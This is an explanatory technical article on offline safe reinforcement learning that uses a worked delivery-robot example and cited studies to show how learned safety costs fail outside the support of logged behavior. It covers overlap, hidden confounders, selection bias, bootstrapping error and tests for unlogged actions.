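# Trusting learned safety costs outside the support of logged behavior

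## What is a learned safety cost, and when do logs support it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from numerical feedback on the results of its actions. This feedback is usually a reward, which rises as the system does its task better. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, called a cost, that measures harm or rule-breaking, such as a collision or speeding. The designer looks for the behavior that earns the most reward while keeping total cost below a set limit.

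Testing dangerous actions to measure their safety cost is often unacceptable, so engineers work offline, from a fixed log of past behavior. The behavior policy is the rule, person or system whose decisions produced the log. The target policy is the new policy whose safety is in question. Sometimes nobody has a formula for the safety cost, so a statistical model has to learn it from the log too, using recorded outcomes or people's judgments. A safety cost learned this way can match every entry in the log and still be far off for an action the log does not contain, and the target policy may take that action.

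### The constrained decision problem

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build it from a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a cost function $c(s,a)$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that shrinks the weight of later steps. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected total reward and cost are

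$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the task is to maximize $R(\pi)$ subject to $C(\pi)\le b$, where $b$ is the cost budget.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to define safety and counts a limit on expected cost among the most popular. Others limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, or require the cost to stay under a threshold at every step with probability one. A limit on expected cost is a fairly weak guarantee because many harmless runs can offset a few terrible ones. It can still limit the risk in a single run. If each violation has a cost of 1 and later costs are not discounted, the probability of any violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations, so a limit of 0.05 per run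 also keeps the chance of a violation to at most 5 percent.

A budget of zero is much stricter. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats it as a hard constraint, under which the policy should never visit a state that incurs any cost. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes $C(\pi)=0$ as its objective because non-negative costs sum to zero only if each of them is zero.

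In an invented example, a delivery robot crosses streets. The state is whether the street is clear or crowded, and the action is whether to cross slowly or fast. Each crossing is an episode with one decision. The safety cost is 1 for a crossing with an incident and 0 otherwise. The reward is 2 for a fast crossing and 1 for a slow one, and the budget is 0.05 incidents per crossing. (A zero budget would rule out every policy, because even a slow crossing of a clear street has an incident one time in a hundred.) The log contains 1,000 crossings by the robot's old controller, which used both speeds on clear streets but always crossed crowded ones slowly. The logged incident rates equal the true ones, so the example has no sampling noise.

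| Street | Speed | Logged crossings | Logged incidents | True incident rate | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Slow | 400 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Clear | Fast | 400 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Crowded | Slow | 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Crowded | Fast | 0 | – | 0.60 | 0.06 |

### Cost model, cost critic, transition model

The last column of the table comes from a cost model, a learned estimate $\hat c(s,a)$ of the true cost function. This one assumes that speed and crowding each add a fixed amount of risk:

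$$\hat c = 0.01 + 0.01\cdot\text{fast} + 0.04\cdot\text{crowded}.$$

It fits all three logged cells exactly and predicts 0.06 for the fourth by adding the two increments. A target policy that always drives fast is on clear streets 80 percent of the time and crowded ones 20 percent, so its predicted cost is $0.8\times0.02+0.2\times0.06=0.028$, well within the budget, but its true cost is $0.8\times0.02+0.2\times0.60=0.136$, nearly three times the budget.

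The log cannot reveal this error. Suppose we add a term $\theta\cdot\text{fast}\cdot\text{crowded}$ to the formula to allow for an extra danger in speeding through a crowd. The product is zero in all 1,000 crossings, so every value of $\theta$ fits equally well. The additive model sets $\theta$ to 0, but the true value is 0.54. Holding back part of the log as a test set doesn't help, because that part has no fast crowded crossings either. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) explains that such estimates are valid only if a model can extrapolate accurately from the actions it was trained on to those of the new policy, and calls this assumption "strong and unverifiable".

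Most tasks run for many steps, and there the quantity of interest is the total future cost. A cost critic $Q_c(s,a)$ estimates the total cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy. In the simplest scheme that Xu and colleagues describe, training pulls the critic at each logged step toward

$$c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big],$$

the logged cost plus the critic's own estimate for the next state, with the next action drawn from the target policy. If the behavior policy never took that next action, the estimate for it is a guess, and the guess feeds back into the value of the step before. Xu and colleagues point out that a system with access to the environment could correct such errors by trying the action. An offline system cannot.

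A critic can therefore be wrong about an action that the log covers very well. Suppose the robot crosses two streets in a row, the second street is clear 80 percent of the time regardless of what happened at the first, and the costs of both crossings are added without discounting. The log contains 400 slow crossings of a clear first street. If the robot makes one of these crossings and the policy drives fast from then on, a critic that relies on the additive model estimates the total cost at $0.01+0.028=0.038$, while the true value is $0.01+0.136=0.146$.

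The third learned object is a transition model, an estimate $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ of where each action leads. It matters most when the cost follows a known rule. A rule such as "1 if the speed exceeds the limit" applies to any state, visited or not, so engineers don't need a cost model. *Monotone Viability Learning* makes an assumption of this kind, that the next state determines the step's cost. If we define the robot's cost in the same way, as 1 if the next state is a collision, we know the cost function perfectly. The missing 0.60 then becomes the unknown probability that a fast crowded crossing ends in the collision state.

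With enough data, correct cost labels make the cost model accurate at the logged state-action pairs, and the logged next states do the same for the transition model. Both models extrapolate at all other pairs. The critic is not guaranteed to be accurate even at the logged pairs, unless the policy it evaluates visits only logged pairs from there on.

### Where cost labels come from

When a written rule defines the cost, a computer can label each step. The Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), a widely used benchmark collection, use costs of this kind. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes DSRL tasks in which simulated runners incur a cost when they exceed a velocity threshold, and simulated balls, cars, drones and ants incur one when they leave a safe region. DSRL's driving tasks require the car to avoid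 other vehicles and stay on the road.

Nobody has a comparable rule for an aggressive lane change or a risky overtaking maneuver. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, replaced the rule with an evaluator, human or automatic, who marks whole stretches of behavior as safe or unsafe. A stretch counts as unsafe if any unsafe state occurs in it. Shorter stretches give more precise information and cost the evaluator more work. Training then gives each step the label of its stretch, and the best-fitting estimate that a state-action pair is safe is

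$$\hat p=\frac{G}{G+B},$$

where $G$ and $B$ measure how often the pair occurs in safe and in unsafe stretches.

An unsafe pair never occurs in a safe stretch, so its estimate is correctly 0. A harmless pair that occurs mostly in the same stretches as accidents is wrongly labeled unsafe. This ideal estimate therefore errs only toward caution, and Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within budget on the inferred cost is also within budget on the true one. The proof requires every pair to occur somewhere in the labeled data, which matters a great deal for fixed logs. For a pair that never occurs, the fraction is zero over zero. Their algorithm reduces this problem by continuing to run the policy and showing the evaluator any trajectory with enough unfamiliar states, because the cost model is prone to error there. Someone with only a log can't do that, and the neural network that stands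 in for the formula will still output a number for the missing pair. *TraCeS* (2025) addresses the narrower problem of tracing a bad label on a whole trajectory back to individual steps.

Comparisons carry less information still. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, used a labeler who says only which of two short clips is safer. They fitted a value to each state so that the clip with the higher sum of values tends to be the safer one. Any change to the values that leaves all those sums alone is invisible to the training, so the comparisons do not determine the value of a single state. Whole trajectories fared better: the ranking of trajectories was reliable on every task they analyzed, while the single steps that landed in the top one percent varied widely from one training run to another. An ordering also has no units, and a budget of 0.05 needs units. Haroon and Fleming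 got around this by asking, for 200 sampled trajectories, a yes-or-no question about whether the trajectory had exceeded its budget. (In their experiments the benchmark's own cost function played the part of the labeler, so human error did not enter.)

The robot's log has none of these problems. Every crossing has a correct label, but the additive model still fails, so the remaining explanation is the log's limited coverage.

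### Occupancy, support and overlap

Occupancy describes how often a policy visits each state-action pair. With discounting, and scaled so that it sums to 1, it is

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The expected total cost is the occupancy-weighted average of the cost function, up to a constant: $C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. If a cost model $\hat c$ replaces $c$ and the occupancy is right, the error in the policy's total cost is

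$$\hat C(\pi)-C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\,\big(\hat c(s,a)-c(s,a)\big).$$

The weights in this sum are the target policy's occupancies, but training makes the errors small where the behavior policy went. For a single decision, the constant drops out and occupancy is the probability of the street times the probability of the speed. In the order of the table, the occupancies are 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for the old controller, and 0, 0.8, 0 and 0.2 for "always fast". The additive model is wrong only in the last cell, where its error is $0.06-0.60=-0.54$. That error has zero weight under the old controller and a weight of 0.2 under "always fast", where it contributes $0.2 \times (-0.54) = -0.108$, the entire gap between 0.028 and 0.136.

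The support of the behavior policy $\pi_b$ is the set of pairs it can produce, those with $d^{\pi_b}(s,a)>0$. Overlap, which statisticians also call positivity, holds for a target policy if

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)>0\ \Rightarrow\ d^{\pi_b}(s,a)>0.$$

Overlap is a relation between two policies, the one that produced the log and the one being evaluated. "Always fast" lacks overlap with the logged policy, but "fast when clear, slow when crowded" has it, so we can calculate the latter's cost from the log without extrapolation: $0.8\times0.02+0.2\times0.05=0.026$.

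In causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates treatment effects, the condition is usually broader. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives it as $0<e(X)<1$, where $e(X)$ is the probability that a person with recorded characteristics $X$ gets the treatment. Everyone must have some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it, because the usual question compares treating everyone with treating no one. Evaluating a specific plan requires less. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) observe in *Positivity* that the data need to contain an action only among the people to whom the plan assigns it.

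Many analyses need a stronger condition, strict overlap, which keeps the probabilities at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, so that $\eta\le e(X)\le 1-\eta$ for some $\eta>0$. For policies, the corresponding condition bounds the ratio of the target policy's occupancy to the behavior policy's, $d^{\pi}(s,a)/d^{\pi_b}(s,a)\le M$. Without such a bound, a few logged events may have to represent much of what the target policy does.

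In *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, Mehrabi and Wager (2024) split this ceiling into two parts. One bounds the ratio of action probabilities, $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_b(a\mid s)$, and the other bounds the ratio of how often the two policies visit each state. The second bound can fail even when the first holds, and they use a queue as an example. In the textbook model, the long-run probability of finding $n$ people in line is proportional to $\rho^n$, where $\rho$ is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. If the target policy brings in more arrivals, the ratio of its probability to the behavior policy's grows without limit, like $(\rho_{\text{target}}/\rho_{\text{behavior}})^n$. Overlap holds because every queue length is possible under the behavior policy, but the log contains very little data on the long queues where the target policy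 spends more of its time.

### Impossible, or merely absent

A finite log shows only part of the support. The fast crowded cell is empty, perhaps because the controller's program forbids that combination, or perhaps because the program allows it at a low rate and it happened not to occur in this log.

Zivich and colleagues give a formula for each case. Deterministic positivity requires that $\Pr(A=a\mid Z=z)\ge\epsilon>0$ for every pattern $z$ of characteristics that occurs in the population. Stochastic positivity requires that, in the sample, the observed share of people with pattern $z$ who took action $a$ is above zero. If the first fails, the second must fail too, but the second can also fail alone by chance. They illustrate this with a small table in which all fifteen people with a certain pattern took the action. In one imagined population, such people could not have gone without it.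 In another, each had a 1 percent chance of going without it. Even in that second population, all fifteen would take the action about 86 percent of the time, so such a sample would be common.

The same arithmetic applies to the robot. A controller that drove fast on crowded streets 1 percent of the time would still leave the cell empty in 200 crowded crossings with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 13 percent. We therefore can't tell from the log whether the controller never drives fast on crowded streets or just rarely does, but we can tell from its source code. In the example, the code forbids driving fast on crowded streets, so that pair lies outside the support.

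The difference determines whether more data would help. A structural gap "will not improve even with an infinite sample size", according to *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023). Under the code as written, the cell would stay empty even after a million more crossings. Under the 1 percent controller, another 10,000 crossings would include about 2,000 crowded ones, of which about 20 would be fast. Collecting data on those 20 would result in about 12 incidents at the true rate.

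More data helps less when actions or states vary continuously. If the log records speed in meters per second, hardly any exact value occurs twice, and almost every cell is empty. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) sets out the definition for this case, which uses probability densities instead of probabilities. In practice, a statistical model has to fill the gaps using information from nearby cases. That is reasonable for gaps left by chance, but it assumes that the model has the right form. Zivich and colleagues show how much the result can depend on that form, even with a flexible method. On their small table, a random forest (a learner that averages many decision trees) gave sensible probabilities when each final branch had to hold at least ten people. With a minimum of five, it could return a probability of zero for the empty cell, and the estimate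 failed because it required dividing by zero. For a gap in the support itself, they list other options: asking about a different population or a different plan, accepting a range instead of a single number, or relying openly on a model's form.

### Causes the log does not record

Overlap is one of three conditions usually needed to estimate causal effects from observational data. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also lists the other two. An action must mean the same thing each time, with no spillover from one case to another, and no unrecorded factor may influence both the action and the outcome (no unmeasured confounding).

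Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, give the example of a driver who brakes because of road or weather conditions that the log leaves out, when the same conditions also change the chance of an accident. Write $u$ for the hidden factor. The log shows the average cost among the cases where the behavior policy chose action $a$. A new policy that cannot see $u$ will incur the average over all cases:

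$$\text{logged: }\sum_u c(s,a,u)\,p(u\mid s,a)\qquad\quad \text{deployed: }\sum_u c(s,a,u)\,p(u\mid s).$$

The two differ whenever the old choices depended on $u$ and the cost does too.

A variant of the robot example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a human operator chose the speed on clear streets, half of the 800 clear crossings were icy, and the log has no entry for ice. The operator drove fast on 300 of the 400 dry crossings and on 100 of the 400 icy ones. A fast crossing causes an incident with probability 0.01 on dry ground and 0.05 on ice, and a slow one with probability 0.01 on either. The fast crossings then produce 3 incidents on dry ground and 5 on ice, or 8 in 400, and the slow ones produce 4 in 400. These counts match the earlier log exactly. But under a policy that drives fast on every clear street, half the crossings would be icy, and the incident rate would be 0.03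 instead of the 0.02 in the log. Overlap holds throughout the clear streets, and further logging under the same operator would still give the wrong figure of 0.02.

Doctors withdraw treatment from patients who move to comfort care at the end of life. Liao and colleagues warn that if medical records omit that context, a policy learned from them may copy the withdrawals.

No test on the log can rule out unmeasured confounders, because their absence is "unverifiable with offline data" (*Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*, 2025). Caution about unfamiliar actions doesn't help either, since the biased cost estimates are for familiar actions. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the two problems as separate, with conservative training objectives for gaps in coverage and causal adjustment for hidden causes.

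The most direct adjustment is to record the missing factor, but this tends to reduce overlap. *A First Course in Causal Inference* credits D'Amour and colleagues with pointing out that each added variable makes it more plausible that the log contains every common cause, but also makes the old decisions easier to predict. An entry for ice would split the robot's 400 fast clear crossings into groups of 300 and 100. If the log also recorded rain, darkness, load and battery level, many of the resulting groups would contain crossings at only one speed.

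## Why does optimization push a policy beyond the logged data?

The robot's log supports a policy that drives fast on clear streets and slowly on crowded ones, which earns an average reward of $0.8\times2+0.2\times1=1.8$. "Always fast" earns 2, and its predicted cost of 0.028 is within the budget, so an algorithm that maximizes reward picks it. If the model had instead overestimated the cost of a fast crowded crossing as, say, 0.90, the predicted cost of "always fast" would have been 0.196 and the algorithm would have rejected it. Optimization therefore moves the policy toward actions whose costs the model underestimates and away from those whose costs it overestimates.

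### Selection

The robot's cost model has one error, which happens to be an underestimate. Errors that average zero cause the same problem once an algorithm can choose among several actions.

Suppose the robot can choose among $n$ fast maneuvers, each with a true cost of 0.08, which is over the budget. Each estimate is off by 0.04, upward or downward with equal probability and independently of the others. An estimate is then either 0.04 or 0.12, and its average is the correct 0.08. All $n$ estimates are high with probability $2^{-n}$, and otherwise the lowest is 0.04, so

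$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i \hat c_i\big]=0.04\,(1-2^{-n})+0.12\cdot 2^{-n}=0.04+0.08\cdot 2^{-n}.$$

| Maneuvers | Chance that at least one looks within budget | Average lowest estimate | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.080 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.060 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.043 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.040 | 0.08 |

The algorithm doesn't have to look for the lowest cost for this to happen. It can pick the maneuver with the highest reward among those that seem to fit the budget, because every maneuver that seems to fit has a negative error. In general, write an estimate as $\hat c=c+\varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ has mean zero. The action passes a limit $b$ only if $\varepsilon\le b-c$, and

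$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid \varepsilon\le b-c]\le 0.$$

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for any decision that minimizes an estimated objective, using Jensen's inequality (the average of a minimum is at most the minimum of the averages). It credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with the name "optimizer's curse". The bias grows with the number of candidates, which also matters when a system samples many answers from a language model and keeps the highest-scoring one.

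Selection favors rarely logged actions because their cost estimates have larger errors. Suppose a maneuver has a true cost of 0.08, which is over the limit. If the log contains many examples of it and the estimate is off by only 0.01, the estimate is 0.07 or 0.09, and the algorithm correctly rejects the maneuver every time. If the log contains few examples and the error is 0.04, the estimate is 0.04 or 0.12, and the maneuver passes half the time. For actions with no data, some extrapolated costs will be too high and others too low, and the algorithm will act on the low ones.

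Standard precautions do not remove this bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that learned a decision policy from data. All but two used an estimated outcome model to evaluate the policy. Their usual justifications were that the model was accurate and well specified, that the historical treatments were random, and that the evaluation used separate parts of the data. Even together, these conditions do not prevent the bias, and model-based methods produced estimated gains of around 60 percent when the true effect was zero. The study concerns benefits, for which the selected estimates are too high, so the same bias makes selected cost estimates too low.

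### Bootstrapping

Each update of the cost critic moves $Q_c(s,a)$ part of the way toward its training target, $c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q_c(s',a')]$. Using the critic's own estimates in its target is called bootstrapping. Over many updates, it can spread an error in the estimate for an unlogged action to the estimates for much earlier states and actions.

Suppose the robot's route has two clear streets followed by a crowded one, and the log contains many runs that crossed all three slowly. The target policy crosses the clear streets slowly and the crowded one fast. The discount factor is 0.9, and the critic starts with the additive model's estimate of 0.06 for crossing the crowded street fast. Repeated updates bring the second street's value to its target of $0.01+0.9\times0.06=0.064$, then the first street's to $0.01+0.9\times0.064=0.0676$.

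| Street | Action | In the log? | Critic's value | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, crowded | Fast | No | 0.060 | 0.600 | −0.540 |
| Second, clear | Slow | Yes | 0.064 | 0.550 | −0.486 |
| First, clear | Slow | Yes | 0.068 | 0.505 | −0.437 |

The error shrinks only by the discount factor at each step. At the first street, the true cost is more than seven times the estimate, even though the log has plenty of correctly labeled slow crossings there. The training loss doesn't reveal the problem, because the critic matches its target exactly at both logged pairs.

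New errors can join the old ones along the way. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, bound the total error $\zeta_k$ after $k$ rounds of Q-learning, a method whose target uses the best-looking next action:

$$\zeta_k(s,a)\le\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the new error from the current round. They expect it to be high at unfamiliar state-action pairs because training never directly reduces it there. If $\delta_k$ never exceeds $\delta$, the long-run bound is $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times $\delta$ at a discount factor of 0.99.

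### The first experiments on fixed data

The early experiments measured reward, for which the dangerous error is an overestimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to value them. They trained a DDPG agent without letting it interact with the simulator, on three kinds of data:

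- everything another DDPG agent had recorded over a million steps of training with strong random exploration;
- the records of a second DDPG agent that was learning at the same time from the same data, but could act in the simulator;
- a million steps by a trained expert.

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The simultaneous case is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same records, yet the offline agent did worse in every trial. With the expert's data, it soon learned to take actions the expert would not have taken, because the critic assigned them high values.

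Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the gap to the online agent's ability to try an action it overvalues and correct the estimate. When the agent has underestimated a safety cost, correcting the estimate this way may involve a real collision.

Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The algorithm's estimated values were huge and positive while its actual returns were negative, and adding more expert data did not close the gap. The researchers note that expert data do not show mistakes. Standard methods often did well on data from a random policy, which included every action.

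*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several algorithms built for fixed data. When given data from a single behavior policy, they did not outperform that policy.

### State drift

A policy can also reach unfamiliar states through familiar actions. Suppose each of the robot's runs has ten clear crossings, and the old controller chose fast or slow at each by a fair coin toss. About half the logged crossings are then fast. A policy that always drives fast makes ten fast crossings in a row, which the old controller did in only about one run in 1,024. If the brakes heat up with each fast crossing, the log of 1,000 runs contains about one example of a robot with brakes that hot. With twenty crossings per run, the old controller would take them all fast in only about one run in a million. Overlap holds in both cases, because the old controller could have produced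 every step of the new policy's run.

Small chances of leaving the support also add up. If a policy leaves it with probability 0.05 at each step, regardless of what happened before, the share of runs that have stayed inside after 20 steps is

$$(1-0.05)^{20}\approx 0.36.$$

If a run has a 5 percent chance of leaving the logged data at each step, the chance that it is still inside after 100 steps is 0.6 percent. To keep 95 percent of runs inside for 20 steps, the chance of leaving would have to be at most about 0.26 percent per step. A run that leaves may come back, but the log has no record of how.

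The critic's training does not adapt to this shift, because the loss weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the log. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that reweighting the loss toward the new policy's states can still give poor estimates if the log lacks the pairs that the policy visits most.

### Why caution works differently for reward and cost

A common safeguard is to train two reward critics and use the lower estimate. This is cautious for reward because an overestimate draws the policy toward a bad action. For cost, the dangerous error is an underestimate, which the lower estimate makes more likely, so the cautious choice is the higher one. Xu and colleagues therefore don't use the lower-of-two rule in their cost critic.

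In the selection example, the chance that one critic wrongly makes at least one of the five maneuvers look within budget is 97 percent. With two critics whose errors are independent and have the same distribution, using the lower estimate gives each maneuver a 75 percent chance of passing and raises the chance that at least one passes to 99.9 percent. Using the higher estimate instead lowers these chances to 25 percent and 76 percent. With the highest of four such critics' estimates, the chance that at least one maneuver passes falls to 28 percent. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four, so that a single underestimate is less likely to make an action look safe.

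These figures depend on the critics making independent errors, but critics trained on the same log may all extrapolate the same way. If every critic simply adds the effect of speed to the effect of crowding, they will all estimate 0.06 for the fast crowded crossing, and the maximum of their estimates will also be 0.06.

Cost estimates also need to be accurate in a way that reward estimates do not. Adding 10 to every reward estimate leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Subtracting 0.04 from every cost estimate also preserves the ranking, but an action with a true cost of 0.08 now appears to meet a budget of 0.05. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe what follows in algorithms that put a price $\lambda$ on cost and maximize

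$$Q_r-\lambda\,(Q_c-b),$$

where $Q_r$ is the estimated total reward. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the estimated cost is over the budget and lowers it when the estimate is under. A small error near the budget can therefore move the price in the wrong direction, and the policy then trains against the wrong price.

### Measured underestimation of cost

Wu and colleagues trained a version of soft actor-critic with a cost penalty on two example tasks. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the cost critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often exceeded the limit.

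In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) made a more precise comparison, averaging over 1,000 episodes. They tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which restricts how far each update can move the policy, and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty on cost with a feedback controller. Both consistently underestimated cost in the environments tested, though the paper shows the size of the gap only as curves. The researchers attribute the gap to selection followed by bootstrapping. Selection occurs because a policy that is over the cost limit moves toward the actions with the lowest estimated cost.

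Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, stores unsafe states that the agent has recently visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. The main experiments covered four navigation tasks and four speed-limited running tasks, with 10 million training steps, six random seeds per method and a cost limit of 25. MICE brought the estimation error close to zero and greatly reduced violations. In two navigation tasks, Gao and colleagues also tried taking the higher of two cost critics. This reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it, which they attributed to remaining correlation between the two networks. Adding a constant to the cost also worked poorly, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

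All of this learning took place online. CPO and PID Lagrangian train on fresh runs of the current policy, so gaps in a log can't explain their errors. MICE also needs fresh runs, both to fill its memory and to estimate the true cost used to correct the critic. A fixed log doesn't provide fresh runs of a new policy. It is reasonable to expect worse underestimation of cost when learning from a fixed log, but these experiments did not measure it.

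Selection may not be the only cause of the measured gap. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, studied five navigation tasks with rare costs, using ten seeds and a cost limit of 10. Their critics also underestimated cost early in training, and both training and test runs exceeded the limit. They blame rare cost signals, and consider the bias a bigger obstacle than how the agent explores. A critic that starts near zero and seldom sees a cost will underestimate it for a while even without selection. The bias of their own method later converged to zero, while the other methods were unstable or too conservative, so lasting underestimation is not inevitable.

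Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) make the same argument from selection and bootstrapping for fixed data in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*. Their algorithm takes the average cost estimate of several critics, adds a multiple of their disagreement, and compares this upper estimate with the budget.

### When a policy stays near the log

Some problems lack one or more of these mechanisms. If each episode has a single decision, there is no bootstrapping and the policy can't influence which states it meets. The original robot example was like this, so selection alone led to "always fast". If the behavior policy tried every action often in every relevant state, the learned policy has few unfamiliar actions to choose.

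A rule can also restrict the policy to state-action pairs in the log. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that such a policy has no extrapolation error when each action has only one possible result and the number of states and actions is finite. When results are random, an exact estimate may require unlimited data even for logged pairs.

More often, algorithms limit how far the new policy's action probabilities can move from the old ones. A usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

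$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}\right].$$

The new policy's divergence from the behavior policy $\pi_b$ is infinite if the new policy gives any probability to an action that $\pi_b$ never takes in that state. A finite limit on the divergence in every state therefore rules out fast crowded crossings. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate $\pi_b$ from the log, and a smooth estimate may give these crossings a small positive probability.

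The limit has to be very tight to guarantee little drift over long runs. Gao and colleagues use a bound that, in terms of total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities), reads

$$\mathrm{TV}(d^{\pi},d^{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}})\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big],$$

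where $d^{\pi}$ here is the distribution of visited states. At a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 99. An average change of 0.01 in the action probabilities could then shift the state distribution by up to 0.99, when the largest possible distance is 1. Gao and colleagues allow a KL divergence of 0.01 per update, which permits an average action change of about 0.07, so at their settings the bound guarantees nothing about drift. Actual drift may be far smaller than this worst case.

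Their limit also applies to the change from the most recent policy. Many small updates can take a policy a long way from where it started, which is less of a problem online because each new policy supplies new data. With a fixed log, the limit has to apply to the distance from the behavior policy. Guo and colleagues use a limit of this kind and prove that, if the KL divergence is at most $\epsilon$ in both directions in every state,

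$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi_b)+\frac{(c_{\max}+\gamma\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{adv}})\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a step. $\epsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the largest value, across all states, of the average amount by which one action from the behavior policy raises the new policy's expected future cost. With $c_{\max}=1$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}=0$, keeping the added cost below 1 requires $\epsilon$ to be under 0.00005 at a discount factor of 0.9 and under 0.000000005 at 0.99. The bound limits only the cost added to the old policy's, so it helps only if the logged behavior was itself safe enough.

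Kumar and colleagues argue that requiring a new policy to stay close to the behavior policy is often a mistake. If the logged behavior is random, the new policy will also act almost randomly, even when the data are good enough to learn something better. They instead let the new policy choose freely among actions whose probability under the behavior policy exceeds a threshold. This keeps unfamiliar actions out of the critic's targets, but a sequence of permitted actions can still lead to rarely logged states, as the ten fast crossings did.

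## Which tests show that a policy takes actions the logs lack?

The robot's log has only four cells, so the empty one is easy to see. In a log with dozens of variables, an analyst has to calculate whether the target policy would take unlogged actions, and many skip this step. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (2023) reviewed 79 studies. Only 20 reported a check for positivity violations, and 54 did not mention positivity. Studies that applied reinforcement learning failed to mention their causal assumptions more often than studies that used statistical techniques called G methods.

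### Estimating the old probabilities

The propensity of an action is the probability that the behavior policy takes it in a given context. If the old controller's code doesn't supply these probabilities, an analyst can estimate them by training a classifier to predict the logged action from the recorded context. The analyst then flags each logged context where the target policy might take an action whose propensity is below a threshold. For the robot, driving fast has a propensity of 0.5 on clear streets and 0 on crowded ones, so the test flags "always fast" in 200 of the 1,000 logged contexts.

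The test has to look up the old controller's propensities for the actions the target policy would take. The actions the old controller took have propensities of 0.5 or 1 in every row of the log, so a histogram of these contains nothing near zero and looks reassuring even if the target policy takes actions the logs lack.

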